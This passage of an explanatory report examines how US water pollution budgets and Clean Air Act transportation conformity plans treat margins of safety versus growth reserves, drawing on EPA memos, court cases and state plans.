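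The changes in the last two rows of the table follow the same procedure, although only one is based on new knowledge about the river. EPA approval does require the state to give its reasons publicly, so a reviewer can ask what officials have learned since the original plan. But the memo doesn't specify how small a margin may become or how much new evidence a reduction needs, so the protection depends on the reviewer asking that question.

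The memo does not directly address using the growth reserve to cover existing pollution that turns out to be higher than planners thought. Suppose the state wants to use the reserve to cover an extra 8 kilograms of existing runoff. EPA describes a reserve as room for future increases, and exempts its use "to permit new or increased discharges". Runoff that was already reaching the river is neither new nor increased. The change would also raise the total share for runoff, which EPA suggests may require further assurance in a revised TMDL. The safer reading is that such a change needs approval.

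EPA also offered states the option of writing permission for some later changes into the TMDL itself, so that those changes need no separate approval. The sample clause allows shifts among point sources or among sources of runoff, for example when monitoring brings new information, as long as neither group's total changes. The clause does not mention the margin, but it rules out moving a kilogram from the margin to a factory, because that would raise the total for point sources.

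Meeting the water quality standard does not make the margin available either. EPA recommends that a TMDL stay in place afterward so that officials can keep using its limits to protect the water. Otherwise a state could treat clean water as proof that it no longer needed the plan, and allow the 15 kilograms to be discharged because nobody had used them.

Because states can release growth reserve without reopening the plan, they have an incentive to label more of what they hold back as reserve and less as margin. The memo does not address this. For example, a state might plan to hold back 25 kilograms and expect many applications. If it labels 10 as growth reserve and 15 as margin, it can release 10 without reopening the plan. If it labels 20 as growth reserve and 5 as margin, it can release 20. EPA has to approve the original plan and could object to a thin margin, but the Act does not set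 a minimum size, so keeping the two accounts separate helps little if the state can set the split to suit expected growth.

### What still applies in 2026

It is uncertain how much of this procedure is official policy. EPA marked the memo "Draft for Review", and a January 2021 snapshot of its website still has that version. It is unclear whether EPA ever issued a final one. Even a final memo would not have bound the states, because EPA wrote in the draft that the memo was not a regulation and that states could develop TMDLs in other ways.

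Parts of the memo have stronger support. The rule that states can shift load from one pipe to another comes from EPA guidance issued in May 2002, which lets states adjust individual shares if the total for point sources does not rise and no local stretch of water is harmed. For the growth reserve, the memo refers to the definitions that mention future sources, but it cites no earlier guidance on how to release the reserve. The Act itself requires a margin and gives EPA the power to approve loads, so a state that reduced the margin in an approved plan on its own authority would face a legal objection even without the memo.

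### Texts that blur the two

The EPA memo that most clearly separates growth reserves from uncertainty margins also mixes them, in a footnote to its passage on reserve capacity. EPA writes there that a reserve may be "particularly relevant" where some sources of the pollutant are unknown when planners develop the TMDL. Its example is PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls), industrial chemicals that persist for decades in soil, river mud and old equipment.

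An existing but undiscovered leak is a gap in knowledge, not growth. Take a PCB budget with the same proportions as the running example, but in grams. The state holds 10 grams a day in reserve, and an old landfill is leaking 4 without anyone knowing. The reserve looks full, so the state can allocate all 10 grams to new dischargers after notifying EPA. Total releases are then 75 + 10 + 4 = 89 grams. The recorded margin is 15 grams, but only 11 remain.

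The footnote is defensible because the landfill will need an allocation once someone finds it, and a reserve can supply one without a long revision. An unlocated leak also fits poorly with the Act's description of the margin, which concerns the relationship between discharge limits and water quality. The 2000 rule would have put uncertainty about loads in the margin, but EPA withdrew it. The problem is that hidden sources and new applicants share the same line. A plan could avoid this by setting aside part of the reserve for undiscovered sources and refusing to issue new permits against that part.

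Crumpacker and Butkus suggest that a stated margin can include room for unknown population growth, which also makes the margin harder to distinguish from a growth reserve. On a strict reading of the memo, the margin would be the safer place for a pooled reserve, because taking anything from it is a revision, whereas a state can release a pool labelled "reserve capacity" with a notice. But a state could reply that it had used only the part of the margin intended for growth and left the part intended for error unchanged. If the plan never gave a figure for each part, EPA would have no number to use in disputing that claim.

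EPA's wording adds to the confusion because it calls both margins and growth reserves "unallocated". When it proposed the rule it published in 2000, EPA described a stated margin as "unallocated assimilative capacity", meaning pollution that the water could absorb but that nobody had permission to release. In the 2012 memo, EPA calls a general growth reserve a "gross, unallocated" reserve. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether the capacity is being held for a future applicant.

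The equation in the memo's definitions leaves out growth, while the one in its later passage on reserves adds it as a fourth term. A plan that lists only three terms may still have room for growth, because the allocations may include it.

Growth room is hardest to see when it is inside a single facility's allocation. EPA allows states to base a sewage plant's allocation on its design flow, the amount of water it was built to treat, even if it now treats less. If a plant discharges 6 kilograms of a pollutant a day but has an allocation of 10, the town can grow into the remaining 4 without the state having to announce that it is releasing a reserve.

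In the meantime, the river receives 4 kilograms less than the plan assumes. A planner might list that difference among the cautious assumptions that make up a hidden margin. The same 4 kilograms would then count as both growth reserve and margin, and the margin would shrink with every new house. The allocations would still add up, so to catch the double count, a reviewer would have to compare the works' present discharge with its allocation and then look for the same assumption in the explanation of the margin.

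### What approved plans contain

Reviews of approved plans could show how often states keep the two amounts separate, but researchers have mostly studied the margin. Crumpacker and Butkus compared plans from several states and listed the methods planners used, which varied widely both for margins stated as a number and for those built into cautious assumptions. Their list does not show how many plans have a growth reserve, how large those reserves are, or how many plans use one amount for both purposes.

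One method they examined for a hidden margin was to define a critical condition, such as a storm or the spring run-off, when pollution does the most harm. Werbach points out in slides for EPA that federal regulations already require planners to take critical conditions into account. A plan that relies on the critical condition alone for its margin may therefore be counting something it had to include anyway, which would leave little to cover an error in the model, however the plan handles growth.

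Stated margins have also ranged from 5 per cent of the loading capacity to more than 40 per cent, according to the slides, and no figure is commonly accepted, not even 10 per cent. In the running example, with 10 kilograms reserved for growth in each case, a 5 per cent margin would let total releases reach 95 kilograms. Under the assumptions used earlier, releases at that level would have a 30.9 per cent chance of exceeding the river's true capacity. A 40 per cent margin would limit releases to 60 kilograms and make that chance negligible. The slides do not give an average or show how many plans fall at each end of the range, so the typical margin is unclear.

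Individual plans show why the layout matters, although a couple of examples cannot establish what is common. The Wisconsin DNR's phosphorus tables for the Door and Kewaunee region list reserve capacity in its own column, beside the loading capacity and the allocations for each stretch of water. A town that wants to expand can look up the available reserve, and a reviewer can compare it with the permits the state issues later.

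An allocation table for Toussaint Creek in Ohio, which Werbach reproduces in the slides for EPA, gives only each facility's name, permit number and phosphorus allocation. The ten allocations range from 0.019 kilograms a day for an elementary school to 2.57 for the village of Genoa's sewage works, which has about 70 per cent of the ten combined. The table omits present discharges, so readers cannot tell from it whether Genoa's share includes room to grow. If a tenth of that share were reserved for growth, the reserve would be 0.257 kilograms a day, more than the entire allocation of eight of the other nine dischargers.

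## How reserves in water plans were later used

When a state adopts a pollution budget, it decides what each held-back amount is for. Whether officials keep to that decision becomes clear only years later, when a town or factory asks for a larger share. Records of how officials respond are scarce, but outsiders can follow at least part of the history of five plans: those for the Columbia and lower Snake rivers, the Wisconsin River, Dumps Creek in Virginia, the Rio Ruidoso in New Mexico and Lake Champlain. Only the Columbia and lower Snake plan appears to have a public ledger of releases from its reserve.

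None of the five histories clearly shows an agency giving part of an uncertainty margin to a growing source. Two of the plans let officials use the growth reserve to correct errors as well. The Rio Ruidoso case comes closest to a loss of margin, but the state openly recalculated the river's capacity, and the challengers lost in both state and federal court.

### A reserve that also covers corrections

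The Columbia and lower Snake rivers are too warm in summer, so EPA issued a budget in 2021 that limits heat. All sources together may warm the water by up to 0.3°C, and sources with discharge permits get a third of that, or 0.1°C. Using a model, EPA estimated that existing dischargers together warm the water by less than 0.1°C, and it set aside the rest of their share as a reserve.

Each of 17 stretches of river has a reserve of 4.8 billion kilocalories of heat a day from June to September. In October, the seven stretches furthest up the Columbia have 2.0 billion. The summer reserve in one stretch is about a third of the allocation for Portland's sewage works and more than 500 times the original allocation for the works in the small town of Pateros, Washington.

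Merz, Loboy and Fricke, who work for EPA and the environmental agencies of Oregon and Washington, explain in *Accessing and Tracking Reserve Capacity and WLAs* (2025) how permit writers can release this reserve. A discharger may draw on it if the discharger is new, expects to grow during the current permit cycle, or has a discharge that new information shows is larger or warmer than EPA assumed. The first two cases are growth and the third corrects an error about an existing discharge, so this is a pooled reserve, although it does not cover errors about how the river responds to heat.

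The permit writer works out how much heat the facility needs and notifies the other agencies. A request for less than 10 per cent of the reserve remaining in that stretch needs no further review. For a larger request, the three agencies have 14 days to approve it or pass their concerns to managers. Because the threshold is a share of the remaining reserve, seven requests of just under 10 per cent each could use more than half of a stretch's reserve without joint approval. However, any agency can ask for a meeting about any request, and heat that a closed facility no longer needs goes back into the reserve.

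By August 2025 the ledger listed two releases, both to existing dischargers. In December 2022 the allocation for a seafood plant in Warrenton, near the mouth of the Columbia, rose from 35.4 million to 42.2 million kilocalories a day. In August 2025 the allocation for the Pateros sewage works rose from 8.9 million to 11.3 million. The increases used 0.14 and 0.05 per cent of the summer reserves in their stretches. The ledger still gives both reserves as 4.8 billion because the releases were too small to change the rounded figure. If a reserve started at exactly 4.8 billion, eight releases the size of Warrenton's would be needed to lower the published figure to 4.7 billion.

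Permit writers have to give a reason when they request a release, but the ledger has no column for it, so readers cannot tell whether Warrenton and Pateros were growing or EPA had underestimated their heat. Warrenton's increase may have been a correction. Its original allocation assumed a discharge at 24.7°C, the same temperature the plan uses for five other facilities, including a port and a shipyard, and EPA used typical temperatures for an industry where it had no measurements. But an expansion would have produced the same ledger entry. Although the plan allows either use, determining how much of the reserve went to growth would require the original request forms.

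### Sources that the first count missed

Wisconsin's rules distinguish the uncertainty margin from the growth reserve more clearly on paper. Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code's *NR 212.73*, in force since September 2016, the margin covers "technical uncertainties" in a plan, and reserve capacity covers new or increased discharges "or other sources not allocated in the TMDL". The last phrase lets the state use the growth reserve for a factory that planners overlooked, even if it has been discharging for decades. The state's 1981 definition covered only new or expanding point sources.

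The phosphorus plan for the Wisconsin River basin, which EPA approved in April 2019, applies this rule. For each stretch of river, the state started with the total allowable load and subtracted natural background and a share for small dischargers under general permits, which cover many similar facilities at once. It then reserved 5 per cent of the rest for growth. If a stretch could take 1,000 pounds a year and the two subtracted amounts totalled 300, the reserve would be 35 pounds.

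Wisconsin DNR's *Total Maximum Daily Loads for Total Phosphorus in the Wisconsin River Basin* gives three purposes for the reserve: future discharges, changes in what current dischargers release, and sources that planners had not identified. The uncertainty margin has no separate number and comes from two cautious choices. The planners probably overestimated the phosphorus that comes from forests and wetlands, and they required larger cuts than most tributaries need in order to protect two downstream reservoirs. These larger cuts provide a margin for the tributaries but not for the reservoirs.

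The state decided that it did not also need a stated margin, because it had an unprecedented amount of monitoring data and considered its understanding of the river "excellent". That may be right, but it leaves the 5 per cent reserve as the only held-back amount shown in the tables, and a reader could easily mistake it for the margin.

The release rules are stricter than the list of purposes suggests. A discharger that wants to expand must show that its request results from higher production or from industrial, commercial or residential growth, and must consider conservation, recycling and better operation of its existing treatment. The state releases reserve only for the flow above what the plan assumed, minus whatever the discharger could save through affordable treatment. An existing factory whose original allocation was simply too low would have trouble qualifying.

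Small dischargers under general permits have an easier route to the growth reserve. Facilities that release cooling water must report their phosphorus every quarter, and if the total exceeds what the state set aside for them, the state can cover the difference from the growth reserve. This would use the growth reserve to cover an error, which the plan explicitly allows.

It is unclear whether Wisconsin has ever used the reserve this way. The state promised a database to track releases, but no public version seems to exist. EPA (2022) approved an update that added ten waters to the plan and did not change the existing allocations. The state could still have released part of the reserve, because it can do so by notifying EPA, without asking for a new approval.

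Sewage works' own allocations also include room for growth, because Wisconsin based them on 20-year design flows, so many towns can grow for some time before they need the reserve. If the reserve runs out, the state must review the plan to see whether the river can take more, for instance because sources have made the required cuts. New measurements could justify a higher limit. But the review would start because growth had used up the reserve, so officials would be looking for extra capacity when applicants most wanted it.

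Wisconsin DNR's *Allocation Tables for Total Phosphorus* (2026), part of a draft plan for the Fox Illinois River basin, still lists reserve capacity for growth in its own column for each stretch. The table's key has no entry for a margin of safety, so any margin in the plan is presumably built into its assumptions too.

Virginia corrected a similar oversight without using the margin or the growth reserve. Its 2004 sediment plan for Dumps Creek left out three small point sources. A few years later the state noticed, reopened the plan to add them, and reduced the allocations for nonpoint sources to make room. EPA approved the change in 2010, just before the three permits came up for renewal. In the running example, the same correction might raise the allocation for pipes from 25 to 26 kilograms and lower the one for runoff from 50 to 49, leaving the margin at 15 and the growth reserve at 10.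 The drawback is that this requires a further cut in runoff, which regulators control less firmly than pipes.

### Why regulators want some flexibility

Reopening a plan takes time. *Helpful Practices for Addressing Point Sources and Implementing TMDLs in NPDES Permits* (2015), the source of the Dumps Creek example, written by staff in EPA's Pacific Southwest office, reports that many plans leave out some existing permitted discharges. Temporary and intermittent discharges are especially easy to miss. On a strict reading, a facility with no allocation is not allowed to release any of the pollutant, even if it has operated legally for years and the planners left it out by mistake.

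Exact accounting is also sometimes not worth the effort. In Maryland's Upper Monocacy watershed, planners grouped industrial and sewage discharges as process wastewater, which made up 0.2 per cent of the total sediment load. The EPA staff suggest that a plan can cover all its insignificant sources with one stated margin, provided it explains how later permits may draw on that margin. They warn planners to check that these sources are insignificant at every scale, because a discharge that hardly affects a whole basin could still overload a small stream.

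Most surprisingly, they write that in "rare circumstances" a permit writer may be able to give part of a stated margin to a facility that the plan left out. The planners must have created the margin partly to cover unidentified point sources, the plan should explicitly discuss this use, and the facility must not be a significant source. They would prefer plans to include a growth reserve. They add that the same approach may suit sources that did not exist when the state wrote the plan.

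If a forgotten laundry has been releasing 1 kilogram a day all along, a permit for that kilogram adds no pollution. It only shows that the discharge was already using part of the margin. If the laundry opens next month, the kilogram is new and leaves the river with less protection than before. A plan could allow the first use and forbid the second, but the staff advice treats them alike.

It also conflicts with Werbach's slides for EPA's Midwest office, which rule out any later use of the margin. Neither document has legal force, and the Pacific Southwest staff state that theirs is not official policy. They cite no permit that has drawn on a margin in this way, so their document is evidence that EPA staff have considered the practice, not that agencies engage in it.

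Regulators' reasons for growth reserves are more familiar. Wisconsin wanted to give businesses a choice of where to locate or expand and to spare existing dischargers from further cuts. Its reserve grows downstream as tributaries join, so it is largest on the large rivers, where large dischargers tend to locate anyway. On the Columbia, existing sources were not using all of EPA's 0.1°C budget. If EPA had allocated all of it in 2021, each later correction would have required cuts elsewhere or a new plan.

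### More capacity from the same river

A sewage works serving the village of Ruidoso and the city of Ruidoso Downs discharges into the Rio Ruidoso, a small river in central New Mexico. In 2017 EPA, which issues discharge permits there, gave the works a nitrogen limit exactly twice the limit in its previous permit. The increase at first looks like a case of an uncertainty margin being used for growth.

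| Pounds a day | Nitrogen | Phosphorus |
|---|---|---|
| Total load in the 2006 plan | 27.2 | 2.72 |
| Final limit for the works in the 2012 permit | 18.9 | 2.16 |
| Total load in the 2016 plan | 84.8 | 3.39 |
| Limit for the works in the 2017 permit | 37.8 | 1.67 |

For the 2006 plan, the state's environment department started from the river's loading capacity, subtracted natural background and a margin of safety, and gave the whole balance to the works, the only point source on that part of the river. This left no growth reserve, so any increase for the works had to come from the margin, from background or from a new estimate of capacity. The federal appeals court opinion by Briscoe (2021), in *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, shows that it came from a new estimate of capacity.

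The state kept its nitrogen target of 1.0 milligram per litre but multiplied it by a different river flow. In 2006 it had used a drought flow, the lowest four-day average that the river reaches about once in three years. In 2016 it switched to the median flow, averaged over 2004 to 2015. Dividing the loads by the target gives an implied flow of about 12,300 cubic metres a day for 2006 and about 38,500 for 2016.

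The state had a scientific reason for switching from low flow to median flow for nitrogen. Low-flow measures suit pollutants that can poison fish within days, but algae respond to nutrients over a long growth cycle, so a few dry days matter less. However, the state kept the low-flow measure for phosphorus, so we can separate the effect of new data from the effect of the new method. With newer flow records, the phosphorus capacity rose by about a quarter. If the state had used the same low flow for nitrogen, the capacity would have risen from 27.2 to about 33.9 pounds. The switch to median flow accounts for the rest of the increase to 84.8 pounds.

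The choice of flow measure also determined whether the permit was possible. Under the low-flow measure, the river's entire nitrogen capacity would have been smaller than the works' new limit of 37.8 pounds, even before counting pollution from other sources.

Rio Hondo, a downstream ranching company that blamed nutrients for algae clogging its equipment, called the new plan a "purely fictional account" of what the river could absorb. The New Mexico Court of Appeals rejected its challenge in 2019, finding that state rules required the low-flow measure for some pollutants but not for nitrogen. The federal court upheld the permit in 2021. The judges accepted that the river would meet its standard under the revised limits, as the Clean Water Act requires, because the new plan used the same target concentrations as the old one.

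Both rulings concern whether the agencies acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons. The federal court applied what it called a "very deferential" standard and did not independently test how much nitrogen the river could take. The flow is, by definition, below the median half the time, and if every source released its full share on such a day, the concentration would exceed the target. The state argues that algae respond to average conditions, a claim that later sampling could confirm or refute.

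The opinion does not support describing this as a margin used for growth. The state had subtracted a separate margin in 2006, and nothing in the opinion suggests that the state regarded the choice of a drought flow as part of that margin. The state revised the plan in public, and EPA approved it. The phosphorus limit for the works also fell even though capacity had risen, so the revision did not favour the works in every respect.

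Even the nitrogen limit was tighter in practice than it looks. The 2012 permit set interim limits of 90.1 pounds a day in warm conditions and 135.2 in cool ones, to give a new treatment plant time to adjust, and these applied until the day before the permit expired. The works therefore went from an effective limit of at least 90.1 pounds a day to 37.8. Still, a planner who uses a drought flow to be cautious has built in a hidden margin, and replacing it with a median flow can remove far more protection than the stated margin provided.

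### Unused room on an overloaded lake

At Lake Champlain, the dispute was over room for growth inside a single facility's allocation. Vermont and New York issued a phosphorus plan in 2002 that divided the lake into 13 sections. The dispute concerned only the Main Lake section, which had a capacity of 110.3 tonnes a year. The plan allocated 3.29 tonnes, or 7,253 pounds, to the sewage works in Montpelier, Vermont's capital. From 2002 to 2007 the works never discharged more than 3,192 pounds in a year, so at least 4,061 pounds, more than half of its allocation, went unused each year.

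In January 2008 Vermont's Agency of Natural Resources copied the full 7,253 pounds into the city's new permit without further calculation. By then the Main Lake was receiving 217.9 tonnes a year, almost twice its capacity, according to the Vermont Environmental Court's *Montpelier WWTF Discharge Permit*. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, appealed the permit.

The agency argued that a limit taken directly from the plan was automatically consistent with it. A state board had sided with the agency in a similar case in 2004, reasoning that a fresh analysis for each permit would make the planning process meaningless. The court found this reasonable a year and a half after the plan, but not after six and a half years, when the lake was clearly far from its target. The court treated the allocation as a ceiling, cancelled the permit and told the agency to consider the works'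 past discharges, better technology, possible offsets and the load from other sources before setting a new limit.

The agency and the city had also submitted evidence that the works would discharge much less than the permit allowed. The judge refused to rely on that evidence. If they believed the works could meet a stricter limit, they should have put one in the application.

The unused 4,061 pounds was not labeled as either a growth reserve or a margin of safety. It gave the city room to grow, and it slightly protected the lake as long as the city did not grow. The permit would have let Montpelier use all of it without further approval. There is no sign that the city did so, and the amount was small, about 1.8 tonnes against an overload of more than 107 tonnes. The main problem was that the plan depended on large cuts in phosphorus, and the load had stayed far too high. A margin of safety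 covers doubt about whether the planned cuts will be enough, but it helps little if sources do not make them.

In 2011 EPA reversed its approval of Vermont's part of the plan because it found the margin of safety inadequate and saw too little assurance that runoff would fall. It issued a replacement in 2016. The margin had been too small from the start, even without anyone drawing on it.

### New sources on a failing river

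Ruidoso and Montpelier already had permits, but a new discharger to a river that fails its standard faces a stricter federal rule, 40 CFR 122.4(i). The rule forbids a permit for any new discharge that would cause or contribute to a violation. If the river has a pollution budget, the new discharger must show that enough unused allocation remains for its discharge and that existing dischargers are on compliance schedules, which are binding timetables for cuts that will bring the river up to standard.

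A growth reserve helps only with the first condition. Suppose existing sources in the running example still release 110 kilograms a day instead of their allotted 75. The plan lists 10 kilograms in reserve, and a factory asks for 4. The reserve is large enough to cover the request, but the river is already 10 kilograms over its capacity of 100. The factory cannot have its permit unless the existing dischargers are on schedules to fix that.

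The federal appeals court for the western states enforced this condition in *Friends of Pinto Creek v. EPA* (2007), which concerned a proposed copper mine in Arizona. As Briscoe recounts, the court threw out the mine's permit because there were no plans or schedules to bring the creek into compliance. The court held that the mining company's offer to clean up pollution from an old mine upstream did not replace the missing schedules.

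Rio Hondo tried to use the same precedent against the Ruidoso permit and failed, because the rule applies only to new sources. An existing plant can therefore double its discharge limit without passing a test that a much smaller new plant must pass.

Where a plan has no growth reserve, states treat new sources differently. Wisconsin requires either a revised plan or an offset, which is an equal cut by someone else in the same watershed. Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, lets new sources in the Alvord Lake basin discharge only if they cause no measurable increase. The Columbia has a reserve, but Oregon still does not let new sources there join a general permit. Each has to apply for an individual permit and draw on the reserve, so an official can check how much is left before releasing any of it.

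The Pacific Southwest staff at EPA list another possibility, requiring the discharge itself to be as clean as the river is supposed to be. In the running example, the standard is 0.1 grams of phosphorus per cubic metre. A new works that releases 10,000 cubic metres a day at that concentration adds 1 kilogram of phosphorus a day, but it also adds enough water to dilute that kilogram to the standard. If the budget counts kilograms and has already allocated them all, the state still has to find an offset for the extra kilogram or revise the plan.

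## US air plans that assign a "safety margin" to traffic

In US air plans, a conformity safety margin is the gap between the emissions a region expects and the most its plan could allow. Federal rules let a state add some or all of that gap to the limit for cars and trucks. US water law uses almost the same term, "margin of safety," for an amount that is supposed to stay unused.

### How a road plan has to fit an air plan

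The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national standards for common outdoor air pollutants, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Since 1977 the Act has barred federal agencies from supporting transport projects that do not conform to the state's air plan. Agencies largely ignored that rule, according to Tatel's opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), so Congress wrote a stricter test in 1990.

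The test is called transportation conformity, and it applies to regions that fail an air quality standard or used to fail it. A metropolitan planning organisation, which plans transport for an urban area of more than 50,000 people, estimates how much pollution traffic will cause once the planned roads and transit lines are in use. It compares this estimate with the motor vehicle emissions budget, which is the air plan's ceiling for road vehicles. If the estimate is within the budget, the region can adopt its road plan and receive federal money for the projects. Otherwise, it has to change the road plan or find other ways to cut emissions.

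Regions must repeat the test at least every four years. Planners calculate vehicle emissions with an EPA model, the Motor Vehicle Emission Simulator (MOVES), because they can't measure every car's exhaust. When EPA updates the model, the estimate can jump even if traffic stays the same, and a region that passed the last test may fail the next one. Planners therefore want slack in the vehicle budget in case traffic grows faster than they expect or the next model produces higher estimates.

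### A surplus called a margin

EPA's *Transportation Conformity Rule Amendments* (2003) gives the example of a region that forecasts that all its sources, from steel mills to cars, will emit 300 tons of carbon monoxide a day. Its plan shows that it could emit 350 tons a day and still meet the standard. The 50-ton difference is the safety margin, and the state can revise its plan to assign any part of it to vehicles.

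Suppose that vehicles account for 100 of the 300 tons:

| Margin assigned to vehicles | Vehicle budget | Forecast for other sources | Total if vehicles use their budget | Left to cover errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| 20 | 120 | 200 | 320 | 30 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 350 | 0 |

The forecast of 300 tons already includes the growth that planners expect, so the margin is room for traffic beyond the forecast. Its size does not depend on how wrong the forecast might be. In the river example, planners subtract 15 kilograms for error before they divide the rest, but in an air plan the margin is whatever is left over. Rapidly improving cars can give a region a large margin even if its model is poor. A region that forecasts exactly 350 tons has no margin, however uncertain its forecast is.

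The 50 tons protect against error as long as nobody assigns them. If actual emissions are 10 per cent higher than modeled, the region emits 330 tons and still meets the standard. If the state has assigned the whole margin and traffic has grown to use it, the same 10 per cent error brings the total to 385 tons, 35 too many.

### What the court struck down in 1999

The Environmental Defense Fund challenged several parts of EPA's 1997 conformity rule, including section 93.124(b). That section applied to air plans that states had submitted before EPA published its first conformity rule on 24 November 1993. If such a plan included a safety margin, the state could submit a revision that assigned the margin to highways and transit. Planners could then use the larger vehicle budget before EPA approved the revision.

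The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck down this provision by two votes to one. Judge Tatel, writing for the majority, held that the Act requires regions to test their road plans against the approved plan where one exists, and that EPA could not let them use an unapproved revision instead. He accepted that road plans using the margin might not cause violations of air quality standards, but found the provision unlawful anyway. States could still assign the margin to traffic once EPA approved the revision.

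Judge Williams dissented. He thought projects within the safety margin would clearly not cause, worsen or prolong a violation, and noted that the Environmental Defense Fund had given no reason to doubt this. He therefore considered a submitted revision a reasonable way to check a road plan against the existing air plan. He also worried that a strict reading of the Act would disrupt local planning, since regions often fall out of conformity for reasons beyond their control.

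Williams was right that assigning the margin keeps the planned total within the limit, but his conclusion also depends on the emissions model and the forecasts for every other source. In EPA's example, if vehicles use all 50 tons, one unexpected ton from a steel mill puts the region over the limit. Neither judge discussed this, because the case was about whether EPA had to approve the revision first, not about what the margin was for.

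In 2003 EPA proposed deleting the provision and said it knew of no region the deletion would affect. It also confirmed that states could still assign margins to traffic. A region with an approved plan can't use the margin until EPA approves the revision. A region without one can use it sooner, once EPA has found the submitted budget adequate, a more limited review than full approval. EPA issued the final rule in July 2004.

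### Twenty per cent for Washington

The Washington, DC, area, which includes suburbs in Maryland and Virginia, has vehicle emissions budgets for nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, which react in sunlight to form ozone. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; District of Columbia, Maryland, and Virginia* (2024) approved new budgets in October 2024.

| Tons a day | Forecast vehicle emissions | Safety margin | Vehicle budget |
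|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile organic compounds, 2025 | 27.92 | 5.58 | 33.50 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 2025 | 46.52 | 9.30 | 55.82 |
| Volatile organic compounds, 2030 | 21.75 | 4.35 | 26.10 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 2030 | 34.26 | 6.85 | 41.11 |

Each margin is 20 per cent of the forecast. EPA does not explain that figure in the 2024 rule. The region's previous plan used the same percentage, however, and in July 2018 EPA gave two different accounts of its purpose.

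The previous plan had two sets of budgets. For nitrogen oxides in 2030, the ordinary budget was 27.4 tons a day and the higher one, with the 20 per cent buffer, was 32.9. In a letter of 18 July, EPA (2018) wrote that the higher budgets would apply only if "technical uncertainties" had pushed estimates above the ordinary ones. By this account, the buffer covered errors rather than growth. The two uncertainties EPA named were changes to the emissions model and the rate at which drivers replace old vehicles.

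Six days later, EPA sent a corrected letter (EPA, 2018) that allowed planners to use the higher budgets whenever they had to base their analysis on different data, models or planning assumptions. Its examples included new assumptions about population, land use and road projects, which would cover a forecast of more housing or a decision to widen a highway. The first letter may have described the region's plan too narrowly. Either way, the corrected letter describes a pooled reserve.

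Under both letters, planners had to document why they needed the higher budget. The 2024 budgets have no such condition. Each year has a single figure that already includes the margin, so planners can use the full amount without a separate release.

By then a model change had shown that the old buffer was too small for one of the errors that EPA's first letter had named. From January 2023 planners had to use MOVES3, a new version of the model. EPA's June 2024 proposal for the new budgets reports that the switch raised the area's estimated nitrogen oxides from road vehicles by 9 per cent for 2025 and 26 per cent for 2030. The new estimate for 2030, 34.26 tons, exceeded even the higher of the two old budgets. Expected growth in driving between 2014 and 2030 had fallen from 17 to 16 per cent, so traffic forecasts did not cause the increase. The new budget of 41.11 tons is half as large again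 as the old ordinary one.

The larger traffic budget leaves most of the region's surplus unassigned. Washington met the ozone standard in 2014, so its plan treats that year's total emissions as the ceiling, and cleaner vehicles have since brought the forecasts far below it. For nitrogen oxides in 2025, the surplus before any assignment is 101 tons a day if planners use the new model's lower estimate of 2014 emissions from off-road equipment, or 119 tons if they keep the old model's estimate, as one of EPA's tables does. The 18-ton difference comes entirely from comparing the results of two models and is about twice the margin that traffic received. Even with the smaller surplus, more than 90 tons remain unassigned.

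A model update can also come with a larger emissions allowance for traffic. In April, EPA (2024) proposed to let North Carolina assign part of a "newly available safety margin" to vehicles around Charlotte after the state recalculated its emissions with the MOVES3 model. If the next model gives higher estimates, the region could lose that allowance after planning roads that depend on it.

### Growth in Klamath Falls, uncertainty in Baltimore

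In August 2025, EPA announced that it had found the vehicle emissions budgets for Klamath Falls, Oregon, adequate. The budgets cover fine particles on an average day from November to February, when EPA (2025) reports that violations typically occur. According to EPA's *Adequacy Status of the Klamath Falls, Oregon Submitted 2006 24-Hour PM2.5 NAAQS* (2025), the safety margin in the 2037 budgets accounts for emissions from future transport projects, which makes it a growth reserve.

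Oregon enlarged this margin with pollution saved elsewhere. Its plan counts 411 woodstoves as removed after 2017 and gives vehicles part of the emissions those stoves would have produced. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; OR; Klamath Falls PM2.5 Redesignation to Attainment* calls this an "extra safety margin" and proposes to approve the whole plan, including the vehicle budgets. EPA lists the vehicle budget for fine particles as 64 pounds a day for 2017 and 77 for 2037, while the one for nitrogen oxides falls from 2,149 to 1,448. The added amount does nothing to protect the city against errors, though giving the stove savings to traffic may be sensible.

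Maryland added a much larger margin around Baltimore for the opposite reason, to account for uncertainty in future transport planning assumptions. In its *State Implementation Plan Revision* (2026), dated 20 May, the Maryland Department of the Environment asks EPA to recognise that the area now meets the 2008 ozone standard. The state forecasts that road vehicles will emit 5.77 tons of nitrogen oxides a day in 2038, but the budget allows 11.80. For volatile organic compounds, the forecast is 7.69 tons and the budget is 11.94.

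Unlike Washington, Baltimore would assign its entire surplus to vehicles. The plan's ceiling is the 2023 level of emissions, which for nitrogen oxides is 95.98 tons a day from all sources. The planned totals for 2032 and 2038, including the buffers, are also exactly 95.98 tons. The forecasts already assume that nitrogen oxide emissions from large industrial sources will rise from about 29 tons a day in 2023 to 40 in 2038. If those sources emitted one ton more than forecast while traffic used its full budget, the region would exceed the ceiling.

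That would not necessarily violate the ozone standard. The department says any year since 2012 could have served as the baseline, because the area has met the standard throughout. In 2011, just before that period, the area emitted 285 tons of nitrogen oxides a day, almost three times the 2023 figure. The region could therefore probably emit well above the ceiling of 95.98 tons a day and still meet the standard, although cuts in pollution blowing in from other states may also have helped keep ozone down.

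The low ceiling is a hidden uncertainty margin. Like the drought flow in New Mexico's plan for the Rio Ruidoso, it depends on a cautious choice of baseline that a later plan could reverse. If Maryland chose an earlier year with higher emissions, it would have a new surplus, which it could also ask to assign to traffic.

Baltimore also relies on monitoring to catch errors. The standard limits the three-year average of each year's fourth-highest ozone reading to 75 parts per billion. If the fourth-highest reading at any monitor exceeds 75 in a single year, the state must study the cause. If the two-year average exceeds 75, the state starts the procedure for extra pollution controls. These checks would reveal errors from any source, including the traffic forecast and the emissions model, but only after ozone had risen.

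### A misleading name or a real confusion?

Much of this can be defended as a matter of naming. The federal definition describes a surplus, with no requirement that it cover errors, so a state that assigns it to traffic is not using up a reserve set aside for them. EPA checks that the planned total stays within the limit. A vehicle budget is also only a ceiling, and Washington's drivers will not emit 55.82 tons of nitrogen oxides just because the budget allows it. Without some slack, a new emissions model could delay a region's road projects even where total emissions were far below the limit.

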